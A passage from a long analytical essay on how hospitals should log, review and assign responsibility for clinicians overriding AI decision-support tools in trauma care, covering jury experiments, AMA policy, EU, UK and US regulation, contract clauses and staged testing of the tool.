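| 55:00 | Added afterwards | Leader: "The doctor scanning told me he couldn't see around the spleen" |

The full log makes it clear that the 12% depended on a scan the team doubted.

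It also exposes a fault in the form. The nurse could choose "clear", "fluid seen", "not done" or "not needed", and none of these describes a poor view. The developer should add an option for one. The second scan can't justify the override, though, because the leader didn't have it at 4:25. She would have had the same good reason to override if the second scan had been clear.

### Recording a reason without delaying treatment

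Hospitals can collect the reason in several ways. The times for the first three methods in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | Time during the emergency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forced field: the order waits until the leader types a reason | Perhaps half a minute, during which the blood waits too | Fresh in her memory, but she may type anything to get past the box |
| One tap on a short list | A few seconds | Exact time, crude reason |
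| Spoken statement that the scribe takes down | A few seconds for the leader, plus a person to listen | Her own words and nearly the right time, if the scribe hears her |
| Completion after the emergency | None | More detail, but times may be minutes out and she may know how the patient fared |

*Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader* (Grundgeiger, Albert and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which senior anaesthetists at a German hospital led simulated cardiac arrests lasting about 16 minutes. Eleven recorded events on a tablet as they worked, while 13 wrote everything up from memory straight afterwards. The median error in recorded times was 38 seconds with the tablet and 171 seconds from memory. When a decision is due within five minutes, an error of nearly three minutes could make the record show that the leader gave an order before the tool gave its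 advice when the order actually came after, or the reverse.

The tablet also cut the final write-up from about 12 minutes to 8, and the researchers saw no sign that it delayed shocks or adrenaline. They didn't measure whether it distracted leaders from working out why the heart had stopped. They studied memory for when things happened, not for the reasons behind decisions. Memory for reasons could be worse, since a leader who knows that the patient died may honestly remember being more worried than she was at the time.

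Electronic forms don't necessarily produce fuller records. Completeness was the same in both of Grundgeiger's groups, and *Implementation of major trauma app* found no significant difference between an app and paper during live trauma calls. Only two patients in that study had major trauma, so it provides little evidence about the busiest cases.

*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 23 studies, describes two real override designs. One is a structured record of overrides for imaging orders, which the review credits to a study by Mattay and colleagues. The other is an "emergency medical exception" that lets staff bypass the tool's recommendation completely.

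The source of the exception is less clear. The review credits it to Fishe in the text but to Mattay and colleagues in the summary table. Fishe's article, *Implementation and Equity Are the Keys for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a two-page editorial, so the exception more likely belongs to the imaging system. The review misattributes at least one other finding, crediting a result about mental health patients to a study of urinary infections. A hospital that wants to copy either design should look at the original system first.

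In Mattay and colleagues' emergency department, staff spent an average of 24 seconds on each alert about a questionable scan and ordered a different scan in 18 of 522 cases. We can't tell from these figures whether the override records were accurate or whether anyone learned from them. But 24 seconds per alert is a long time for a leader with a bleeding patient, especially if the tool also raises many false alerts.

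An emergency exception would need changes for trauma, because almost every patient would qualify for it and most log entries would soon be exceptions. When the trauma team leader acts against the AI's advice, her order should go through immediately and the log should record the override. She can say why in a few words, which the scribe writes down and matches to a reason on a list. If an override needs more explanation, she can add a dated note within the hour, leaving the original entry unchanged. The same steps should apply when she follows the advice, so that agreeing isn't less work than overriding.

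Recording decisions and disagreements depends on having a scribe, and some trauma rooms have one. *The impact of a qualified medical documentation assistant on trauma room management* (Lucas, Mathieu and colleagues, 2020) compared a documentation assistant's records with those of the treating doctors in a German unit. Speech-recognition software could do the job more cheaply, but *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns that clinicians may have to answer for text they didn't fully produce, and that omissions in it can be hard to spot. A leader who disputes an AI tool's advice shouldn't have to rely on a faulty transcript from another tool.

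### How an override might look to a jury

An experiment published in March 2026 tested whether jurors care how a doctor used AI before rejecting its finding. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about an invented malpractice case in which a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain on a CT scan that the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient had signs of a stroke and received a drug that worsened the bleeding, causing irreversible brain damage.

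Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. The rest read that he had looked twice, once before the flag and once after. He found no bleeding in either version.

| Version | Participants | Found a breach of duty |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, after the AI flag | 142 | 106 (74.7%) |
| One reading before the flag and one after | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

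The gap is 22 percentage points, and the counts imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the experiment measured blame and can't show that reading twice is safer. It didn't explore the jurors' reasons either. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. That explanation doesn't fit very well, because the radiologist had rejected the machine's finding. Jurors may have thought he hadn't looked hard enough.

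The researchers chose radiology because AI is more established there than in other specialties. A trauma case differs in ways that could change the verdict:

- The AI was right. At the lower threshold in the earlier hospital example, nearly three-quarters of the tool's alerts would be false. AJMC notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.
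- A CT scan stays the same between readings. A bleeding patient changes, so a leader who decides at minute 2 and again at minute 4 is judging different evidence.
- The radiologist worked alone and could take time for another look. A trauma leader depends on what several other people tell her, and another look may delay treatment.

Real jurors also hear witnesses and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. The result is one more reason to record the leader's own view before the patient arrives, when there is time.

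### Will the log discourage good overrides?

A permanent record of every disagreement could make leaders afraid to disagree, as some of the physicians Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed already were. Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-jury experiment, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." In the team's earlier work, mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for a mistake if the radiologist had disagreed with the AI than if they had agreed with it. Baird's colleague Michael Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that people tend to believe AI is more accurate than it is.

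This is a serious objection, although the experiments tested jurors and don't show that doctors override less often when software keeps a log. Getting rid of the log wouldn't solve the problem, because after a death the leader would still have to explain herself, with only her memory and incomplete notes to support her.

Records can help the doctors who make them. In *Quality Improvement in Pediatric Head Trauma with PECARN Rules Implementation*, doctors completed a computerised form when deciding whether a child with a head injury needed a CT scan. The form went into the medical record and documented why a doctor had decided against scanning. That decision is easier to defend than an override, because the decision rule supported it. But an override is also easier to defend if someone recorded the reason at the time, such as "poor view on scan, patient still grey".

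The log should also include the tool's error rate. Mock jurors in the earlier experiments were less inclined to blame radiologists when they knew how often the AI was wrong. A leader who rejected an alert looks careless to a reviewer who assumes that alerts are usually right, but less so if the hospital's own figures show that three in four are false.

The hospital can also protect the review itself. Staff should be able to discuss a case frankly without their comments becoming evidence for disciplinary action, and the hospital should promise in writing that a reasonable override with a bad outcome isn't misconduct. Some places protect review discussions from use in lawsuits, but the protection varies and often doesn't cover the patient's record or the log, so leaders need to know its limits before they rely on it. The hospital shouldn't use this protection as an excuse to withhold information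 from the family. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who answers for an AI-assisted decision and understand the reasons for it.

The most useful change would be to review accepted recommendations as closely as rejected ones. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations in a year and 25 are wrong. Leaders reject 20 recommendations, 12 of them wrong and eight right. They accept the other 80, including 13 wrong ones. A committee that reviewed only rejections would find the eight mistaken ones but miss the 13 cases of over-reliance. Leaders would also soon learn that they could avoid review by accepting the tool's recommendations.

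*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured procedures for overrides and warns against both blind acceptance and automatic dismissal. Reviewers should therefore ask what a leader knew and if she checked the recommendation against the patient, both when she accepted a wrong recommendation and when she rejected a right one.

### Reviewing the cases

The committee should review every death from bleeding and every serious transfusion reaction, whatever the tool advised. It should also review a random sample of other cases in which leaders followed the advice, rejected it or received no alert. Cases without an alert matter because they involve no disagreement with the tool for anyone to notice.

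Reviewers should first read the log only up to the decision, without knowing what happened to the patient, and write down whether the decision was reasonable. They can then read the rest. Otherwise, they will judge the same override more harshly if the patient died than if the patient did well.

MedLog's pilot in a Vietnamese hospital shows how hindsight can mislead. A model alerted clinicians when patients with tetanus might be getting worse, and clinicians could mark each alert as they received it. For one patient, they confirmed eight alerts and dismissed or doubted five others that came within six hours before he became severely ill. He had another 20 alerts that weren't close to any deterioration, so clinicians had some reason to doubt the tool, even though those five look like missed warnings in hindsight.

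The pilot's software labelled an alert "handled" if a clinician interacted with it and "ignored" if not. Clinicians ignored more alerts for the sickest patients, possibly because they already knew how ill those patients were. A trauma log should distinguish advice the team leader rejected from advice that came late, that she never heard, or that she had already acted on. Bruckelt and colleagues' study of TraumaFlow lacked these categories.

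Some problems are visible only when many cases are reviewed together. In Bern, doctors complained that alarms kept sounding just after patients arrived. The log showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, and the hospital stopped sending those to doctors. Saleem and colleagues recommend tracking how often staff accept and override advice, by patient group and clinician seniority. If residents accept nearly all the advice while attendings reject a third of it, the residents may have seen easier cases or may not feel free to disagree.

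If a hospital films resuscitations, reviewers should watch the video alongside the log. The video can show whether the nurse read the recommendation aloud and whether anyone objected.

### How a junior can challenge the tool or the leader

Junior staff are often best placed to notice an error. The nurse entering data may know that the blood pressure cuff was loose, and the resident holding the ultrasound probe knows how good the view was. But junior staff may also be the least confident about contradicting software. Saleem and colleagues cite a study across 12 Australian emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians had more difficulty interpreting an AI tool's output.

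A junior team member can challenge the model without understanding it by naming the finding that looks wrong, for example, "The tool has 140, but the monitor shows 104." Anyone in the room should be allowed to ask for an input check this way, and whoever entered the figure should correct it or confirm it aloud.

Challenging the leader is harder, particularly when the tool agrees with her. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, two juniors gave way even to a "nurse" who argued back. Many hospitals teach a "two-challenge rule", in which the junior states the concern and, if the leader doesn't respond, states it again. If she still doesn't respond and the patient is at risk, he goes to the attending or another senior doctor. He should propose an action along with the objection, such as "I'm worried she's bleeding. Can we order blood now and repeat the scan?"

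When the leader repeats the tool's advice aloud, she can add, "Any reason not to?" This takes a couple of seconds and gives people permission to disagree with both her and the software. She still makes the decision, and the team shouldn't delay urgent treatment to argue. The scribe should record the concern and her answer, identifying the speaker by role rather than by name, because juniors may keep quiet if the record links them to every mistaken objection.

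Juniors should practise this in simulated cases where the tool is wrong and an instructor playing the attending insists it is right. Attendings should take part too, including in cases where the junior's objection turns out to be mistaken, because how they respond to it will affect whether the junior speaks up next time.

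## Dividing duties among clinician, hospital and developer

A hospital can use a good audit log to work out what each person did before a patient was harmed. But it can fairly judge whether someone failed in a duty only if everyone knew their duties beforehand.

The law often does not specify how clinicians, hospitals and developers share responsibility. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a November 2025 World Health Organization survey of Europe, which found that fewer than one in ten countries had standards for who is liable when an AI system makes an error. The piece adds that the United States has no coordinated national approach, and that many organisations still improvise when assigning responsibility after AI has contributed to harm.

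### What each party controls

For the moral reasons given earlier, each party should answer for what it could have known about and changed. For a trauma tool, this leads to roughly the following division of duties.

| Party | What it controls | What it must answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the outcome the model predicts, the claims in the sales material, the updates | A model that performs worse than claimed; a weakness it knew about, or should have looked for, and didn't disclose |
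| Hospital | The purchase, the choice of patients, the alert threshold, the data feeds, training and staffing | Using the tool on patients it doesn't suit; skipping local tests; leaders who have no time or training to question the advice |
| Treating clinician | The examination, the questions she asks her team, the treatment order | What she saw and heard, how far she checked the advice in the time she had, and why she acted |

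Developers, hospitals and clinicians often have to pass information to one another. For example, a developer may know that its model underestimates bleeding in people who take beta blockers, drugs that keep the pulse from rising. The trauma team leader needs to know this when treating such a patient, and the hospital has to make sure she does, through training and a note on the screen. If the developer emails the warning to a manager who has left the hospital, it can claim to have disclosed the problem without making patients any safer. The hospital should name the person who receives such warnings and the person who confirms that every leader has seen them.

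A party also can't give up a duty by giving up control. If a hospital lets the developer install updates automatically, the developer chooses the version, but the hospital still has to explain why it agreed to automatic updates.

### Three invented failures

A van hits a 58-year-old pedestrian. At minute 3, the AI tool's screen shows a 42% risk of major bleeding and lists two reasons, a rising pulse and an unstable pelvis. A nurse reads this aloud. The team leader has trained with the tool and has time to check, but she says "it always says that", doesn't examine the pelvis and gives no blood, and the man bleeds to death.

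The leader is mainly responsible. The inputs were right, the estimate was sound and nobody had discouraged her from acting on it. If she had examined the pelvis, found it stable and said so, her decision would have been much easier to defend, even with the same result. A court would probably ask what a reasonably competent leader would have done for this patient, rather than whether she followed the software. But her remark should also worry the trauma director. If three in four of the tool's alerts are false, the director has to explain why the hospital chose a threshold that produced so many false alerts that leaders learned to ignore the tool.

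The next failure starts with the hospital, which buys a tool that predicts clotting failure. The developer's instructions exclude patients on blood-thinning drugs, as did the study of the real coagulopathy network, but the hospital switches the tool on for every injured adult. An 81-year-old man who takes warfarin falls on the stairs. The screen displays a 6% risk, so the leader waits for a laboratory result before treating his clotting, and the bleeding inside his skull gets worse.

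The hospital had months to compare the exclusions with its own patients, many of whom are old and take blood thinners. The leader's share of the blame depends on whether she knew about the warfarin, because any trauma doctor knows what warfarin does. The developer also bears some of the blame, because it could have added one question about blood thinners and withheld the estimate if the answer was "yes" or "unknown". If its sales staff had called the tool suitable for "all adult trauma", much of the responsibility would shift to the developer, whatever the instructions said.

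Finally, suppose a developer retrains its bleeding model and the new version estimates half the true risk, so a patient with a 30% risk gets an estimate of 15%. Before the release, the developer checked only the area under the curve, which hadn't changed. With an alert threshold of 20%, patients whose true risk is between 20% and 40% no longer trigger an alert. If the hospital treats 60 such patients a year and their average risk is 30%, the model will miss about 18 bleeding patients a year who would previously have triggered an alert.

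The developer should answer for this fault, since checking calibration is basic work. A leader who waits because the screen displays 15%, and who sees nothing alarming in the patient, has done little wrong. The hospital's share depends on whether it had a chance to find the fault. Watching the number of alerts probably wouldn't have been enough. At a hospital with 250 alerts a year, the monthly count would fall from about 21 to 16, which could easily happen by chance in a single month. Running both versions of the model on last year's patients would have exposed the missing alerts the same day. If the developer gave two months' notice and the hospital didn't run that comparison, they share the responsibility. If the developer changed the model overnight without notice, the hospital could probably have done little except refuse a contract that allowed such changes.

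### What the American Medical Association proposes

The American Medical Association (AMA) published four texts on these questions in autumn 2026, none of which is law. The AMA represents physicians, who have an interest in how liability is divided. In its survey *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), physicians ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory changes that would build their trust, and 81% used AI in their practices.

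On 13 October the AMA released *A Governance Framework for Agentic AI Assuming Clinical Functions*. Agentic AI is software that carries out tasks with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, sets out its four questions:

- What clinical function does the AI perform?
- What evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, and under whose oversight?
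- Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

The AMA wants health care providers to revisit the questions about evidence and oversight as they monitor the AI. Its main principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". For example, a hospital might let a bleeding tool warn the blood bank for a year, then let it recommend transfusions only if the results are good. Most trauma tools are less independent than the software the AMA had in mind, but the questions apply to them too.

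The liability framework followed on 29 October. The AMA presented it as a call for clear accountability that would protect patients and support responsible innovation. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, says it builds on the earlier guidance by describing each party's responsibilities in more detail. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the framework divides accountability by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers are accountable for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. This limit on physicians' accountability is important in trauma, where a leader may have only seconds to consider the advice.

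The AMA's policy-making House of Delegates went further on 9 November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association will campaign for legal protection for physicians who decide against using an AI tool or reject its advice. If a defective product harms a patient, the policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable "rather than the physician". The AMA's press release on AI and the title of doctor distinguishes AI as a tool that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine, and another AMA page states the association's position in its title, *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

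The legal protection for declining the tool's advice could be narrow or broad. Under a narrow law, rejecting the advice would not in itself count as evidence of negligence, so leaders would be free to disagree with the tool. In the pedestrian's case, the leader would still have to answer for failing to examine the pelvis. Under a broad law, she might escape liability altogether because the evidence she ignored came from software. The pedestrian's family would then be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the tool.

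Moving all the liability for a defective product to the vendor has a similar problem, because two parties can be at fault for the same death. If the bad update displayed 15% and the leader also ignored a patient who was turning grey, the vendor and the leader both contributed to the death. The October brief, which assigns liability according to what each party controls, handles this case better.

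Vesti.ru's *в США медики требуют защитить их от судебных исков за ошибки ИИ*, a Russian summary of an Axios report, says that the AMA also wants institutions to be liable if they require staff to use AI. If the summary is accurate, a hospital that made its bleeding tool compulsory would take on more risk under the policy than one that made it optional. That seems fair, since a compulsory tool leaves the leader less choice.

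The AMA released the fourth text on 12 November with the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. *AI and the Practice of Medicine: Examining Accountability and Responsibility in the AI Era* contains the proceedings of their joint forum. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, a post by cfelixcpa (2026), reproduces the start of the announcement, which lists the forum's priorities as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. Such proceedings can influence future rules, but they don't bind medical boards.

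The boards' federation has been stricter in the past. Its guidance emphasised human accountability (FSMB, 2024). JD Supra quotes its view that a doctor who uses AI is "ultimately responsible" for doing so and must answer for any resulting harm. Law360 reports that this applies even if the hospital supplied the tool. The federation accepted that how far a board should hold a physician accountable depends on context, but it placed clinical decision support at the high-risk end of the scale, where it wants more scrutiny.

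Under a strict reading of the 2024 position, the leader would be to blame for the bad update, which she had no means of detecting. The position also matters to her in a way that liability rules don't, because she could lose her licence herself, whereas a vendor can pay damages on her behalf.

In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework under which physicians remain ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect the patient's goals, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. The framework can fit with the November policy if the leader still has to explain her decision and the vendor pays for defects in its product.

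A rival proposal would make the AI company the provider of care. In Nonalgorithmic, Azra Bihorac describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. States would license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI, sometimes without a human supervising each case. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The bill's one real attraction is that the company would owe duties directly to the patient and couldn't blame a nearby doctor. But it caps some damages for companies in a trial scheme, and the physician a company names as medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's outputs. Bihorac objects that a company can be fined but can't be examined and asked to explain a choice the way a doctor can.

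### California's law on independent judgement

Unlike the AMA's policies, a state law can bind a hospital. California's law on clinicians' independent judgement takes effect in January 2027. Hospitals there should use the statute's exact wording in their override policies and ask a lawyer whom the law protects clinicians from. A clinician who is protected from an employer's punishment for rejecting the tool's advice wouldn't necessarily be protected from a patient's lawsuit or a medical board.

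Other states are taking different approaches. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), by an emergency physician who recently joined an AI care company, describes a New York bill that might make it illegal for AI to give even basic medical guidance. It also mentions a California law that requires that patients be told when AI is involved. A developer that sells one tool nationwide may therefore need different settings for different states.

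### When American decision support counts as a medical device

If software is a medical device, the FDA can require evidence before it goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support for clinicians only if it meets all four of these conditions. The examples are invented.

| Condition | Would probably meet it | Would probably fail it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images or signals | Uses a blood pressure that a nurse typed in | Reads the ultrasound picture or the heart tracing |
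| It displays or analyses medical information | Lists findings beside the hospital's guideline | Few trauma tools would fail this one |
| It supports a health professional's decision | Suggests activating the haemorrhage protocol | Activates the protocol itself |
| The professional can independently review the basis for its advice | Displays the four items of the ABC score | Displays "35%" from a model she can't check |

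The last condition is the hardest to meet in trauma care. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as a device because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency revised its guidance in January 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the change lets tools that assist doctors operate with less oversight, and software falls outside device regulation if a physician can independently review the basis for its advice.

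A leader won't read a page of explanation in two minutes while a patient bleeds, though a developer might argue that providing one qualifies its bleeding tool for the exemption. The hospital should ask which passage of the current guidance the developer relies on for urgent decisions, and should time its own leaders as they try to check the tool's advice. If most of them can't check it in time, the hospital shouldn't accept the exemption without written advice from the FDA or a specialist lawyer.

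Device status changes the hospital's duties too. A hospital that learns a device may have contributed to a patient's death has to report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer. If the software is exempt, the FDA hasn't reviewed it before sale, so the hospital's own tests matter more.

Clearance covers only the use that the developer applied for, so it wouldn't have helped the hospital that ran its tool on patients taking warfarin. A billing code is weaker evidence still. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* explains that hospitals may be able to bill for an AI service that still needs FDA clearance before anyone can lawfully use it. (The AMA runs the coding system. Its proposed new codes would let hospitals charge for analyses that no physician has performed, which sits a little awkwardly beside its statements about physicians'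 judgement.)

### European rules on oversight, logs and defective software

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and a trauma tool can qualify in two ways. The Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. AI that is a medical device, or part of one, is also high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as most software that guides treatment does.

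EU lawmakers have delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that ranks patients by urgency could therefore have to meet them eight months before one that recommends giving blood to a single patient. A tool already on sale by the relevant date may be exempt from most of the duties until its developer significantly changes the design, so hospitals can't assume that an older tool complies.

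For human oversight, the Act requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. The hospital has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover much of what makes it fair to hold a leader accountable. They address time less fully, so a leader could have the right to reject a recommendation but not enough time to do so.

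High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for trauma care, because a family may sue years later and a review committee comparing two versions of a model needs more than six months of cases. A hospital should keep the logs as long as it keeps the patient's other records, if privacy law allows.

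Compensation comes under a different law, the new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

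After the bad update, a family in Paris could use the directive to claim against the developer, which remains liable for defects in updates it controls. The pedestrian's family couldn't, because the tool worked. The case of the man on warfarin is less clear. His lawyers would have to argue that a clotting tool is defective if it gives an estimate without asking about blood thinners, and the developer would reply that its instructions excluded him.

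### Professional and legal duties in the United Kingdom

A family in London would probably have a harder case. According to Mondaq, courts have held that software isn't a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the law in England and Wales that makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. The law isn't entirely settled, and the Law Commission plans to review it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, thinks the Act would cover AI built into a physical product but not standalone AI. The family would therefore have to show that the developer, the hospital or the doctor had been negligent.

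Medical Protection, which defends doctors, wants the law changed. The taskforce sees an advantage in negligence law because it is flexible enough to fit the facts of each case. A court can ask who owed the patient a duty of care, what standard they had to meet, and whether their failure caused the harm. This approach suits cases where several parties are at fault, but the patient's family still has to find out what happened inside the software, which could be slow and expensive.

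Professional duties apply however this debate ends. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors across the UK, applies its ordinary standards to AI, so doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make with it. Its core guidance, *Good medical practice*, also requires them to work within their competence, keep clear records and raise concerns when patients may be at risk. A leader who doesn't understand when the bleeding tool fails should say so before her next night shift, and the hospital should treat that as a request for training.

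England also has two safety standards that divide the work sensibly. DCB0129 applies to organisations that make health software, and DCB0160 to those that use it. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and keep a log of hazards and what it has done about them. Comparing the two logs can reveal gaps, such as a warfarin hazard that the developer has listed and the hospital has missed.

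### What to put in the contract

A contract can settle who sends which information and who pays, but a patient can still sue a doctor and a medical board can still investigate one, because neither the patient nor the board signed the contract.

Becker's Hospital Review recommends version histories, time-stamped audit trails, stated limits on use, and revalidation after any important update. The draft clauses below are based on these recommendations and the failures described earlier, and are meant for a lawyer to adapt. The time limits are suggestions.

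| Subject | Wording to seek |
|---|---|
| Patients | The developer lists the patients the tool suits, those it left out of testing and those for whom it performs worse. |
| Updates | The developer gives 60 days' notice of any change to the model and supplies calibration results. The hospital decides when to switch and can return to the previous version. |
| Faults | The developer tells a named person within 24 hours of learning about a fault that could affect treatment, including one found at another hospital. |
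| Records | The hospital controls the audit log and can export it. The developer keeps every version in working order for as long as a patient could bring a claim. |
| Claims | The developer pays for harm caused by a defective model, update or instruction, and carries enough insurance to do so. |
| Openness | The hospital may share test results and incidents with regulators, patients and other hospitals. |

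An urgent security repair may not be able to wait 60 days, so the contract should let the developer install it sooner if the repair leaves the model unchanged. The insurance matters because a small company that promises to pay for everything can still go bankrupt after its first large claim.

The hospital should refuse any clause making the clinician solely responsible for every decision involving the tool. Such a clause protects the developer, and Liu and Wu's experiment offers no evidence that telling doctors they are fully responsible improves their decisions. A small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power to refuse, but it could buy jointly with other hospitals or adopt the terms that a larger trauma centre has already negotiated.

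### What to put in the hospital's policy

The local policy deals with the relationship between the hospital and its own staff. It should fit on two pages, because leaders have to remember it. A first draft could include these rules:

- The active trauma team leader makes the decision, and a recommendation is never an order.
- Leaders are expected to consider the tool's advice for adults who may be bleeding, if it arrives before they have to act. The tool gives no estimate for children or for any other group on the developer's list of exclusions.
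- The hospital will not discipline anyone merely for following or rejecting advice. Reviewers will ask what the leader knew, what she checked and how much time she had.
- Nobody leads with the tool until they have practised on cases where it was wrong.
- The clinical information lead, or a named deputy at night, can switch the tool off immediately without asking the developer.
- After serious harm, the hospital preserves the log, makes any report the law requires and tells the developer. One named person explains to the patient or family what part the tool played.

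The hospital should also say what it will do for a leader who faces a claim or a board investigation after using the tool as instructed. At a minimum, it can promise to pay for legal advice and hand over the complete log, including the model's error rate and any faults the developer has admitted. Before signing the contract or adopting the policy, the hospital's lawyer and trauma director should go through the cases of the pedestrian, the man on warfarin and the bad update with the developer, and write down who would pay and who would speak to the family in each.

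## Testing whether the tool helps patients and keeps clinicians in charge

A contract and a policy settle who answers for a failure, but a hospital still has to test whether the tool helps patients and whether the trauma team leader still makes the decision. A tool can pass one test and fail the other. For example, bleeding patients might get blood sooner because leaders order it whenever the screen displays "activate", without examining the patient.

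### Six tests in order

The first three tests in the table don't change how anyone treats a real patient, so a bad tool should fail there.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show | Stop, or go back a step, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation: run the tool on the hospital's past patients | Accuracy and calibration at the chosen alert threshold | Whether live data will reach the tool in time | It does no better than a score on a card, or recalibrating it doesn't correct its estimates |
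| Silent mode: run it on current patients with the output hidden | Whether the inputs arrive, and whether the tool finds patients whom leaders overlook | How leaders will react to it | Most estimates come after the decision, or leaders had already recognised nearly everyone it flags |
| Simulation with whole teams | What teams do when the advice is right, wrong, late or missing | Whether patients do better | Treatment starts later, or teams follow dangerous advice and a redesign doesn't help |
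| Limited live use: a few trained leaders, with technical staff on hand | Software faults, distraction, whether people keep using it | Benefit to patients, or rare harms | A fault may have harmed someone, or leaders often don't hear the advice |
| Controlled trial | Whether care with the tool differs from care without it | Whether the effect will last or appear elsewhere | Harm outweighs benefit, or the benefit is too small to matter |
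| Continued monitoring | Drift, falling use, loss of skill | What caused a change, since there is usually no comparison group | Accuracy or unaided skill falls below a limit set before launch |

Many evaluations stop at the first row. Of the 20 emergency department studies whose testing Saleem and colleagues assessed, seven used only past data, eight tested a tool live or on new patients, and one used simulation.

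Before each test begins, the trauma director should write down which results would stop it, and give someone outside the project the power to stop it if those results occur. People who have spent two years on a tool can usually find a reason to excuse a poor result.

### Past records and silent mode

AI tools often rank patients well when tested on past records. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, combined four studies of AI triage in adult emergency departments and got an area under the curve of 0.874. They warn that this result doesn't show that the tools beat ordinary triage at the thresholds hospitals use, or that patients do better. AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026) reports a similar figure, about 0.87, for a trauma model tested on patients from outside its development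 data. The model outperformed the Shock Index, but a hospital would still need to know how many of its own bleeding patients the model would miss.

One hospital's records can give only a rough estimate of a tool's sensitivity. If the tool catches 68 of the 80 bleeding patients in a year's records, its estimated sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 91%. The hospital may therefore need several years of records, particularly to measure sensitivity separately for older patients.

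Silent mode can also show whether the output would come early enough to use. Trauma News describes an earlier study of APPRAISE, an American system that looks for signs of severe bleeding in a patient's vital signs. Its notifications "would have been available" within ten minutes of the start of monitoring, and as much as 20 to 40 minutes before the patient reached the trauma centre. According to Andrew Reisner, an emergency physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, the information ambulance crews called in was enough to identify life-threatening bleeding in only about half of the patients studied. The hospitals would have had time to prepare, but the study can't show whether they would have done so or chosen the right patients.

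During a silent test, clinicians can record their own predictions for comparison with the tool's. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises a study of 46,912 visits to six New York emergency departments. Triage nurses correctly predicted 64.8% of hospital admissions and the model 70.8%. It is harder to establish whether a patient needed blood than whether they were admitted.

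A trauma hospital could adapt the method used in a Riyadh study, *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*. When ChatGPT and the emergency physician chose different triage levels, a consultant reviewed the patient's information without knowing what either had decided. The consultant saw only these disagreements, so a trauma hospital should add a random sample of cases where the tool and the physician agreed, to catch shared mistakes.

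The hospital should also decide beforehand whether anyone will watch the hidden output live. A researcher who sees a 60% risk of major bleeding while the team waits would find it hard to keep quiet, and speaking up would end the silent test for that patient. The simplest solution is for everyone to look at the results later. If the hospital thinks the estimates are too reliable to ignore, it should move on to the next test.

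### Simulation with whole teams

Researchers can safely give a team wrong advice only in simulation. Each team could treat four simulated patients. The tool would correctly flag bleeding in one, miss it in another, and wrongly flag it in a third. The screen would go blank while the team treated the fourth. Comparable teams would treat the same patients without the tool. The whole team has to take part, including the nurse who enters the data, because testing a leader alone at a computer wouldn't show whether leaders mishear recommendations or overlook juniors' objections.

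In this invented result, 20 teams have the tool and 20 don't.

| Simulated patient | Teams giving blood within five minutes, without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
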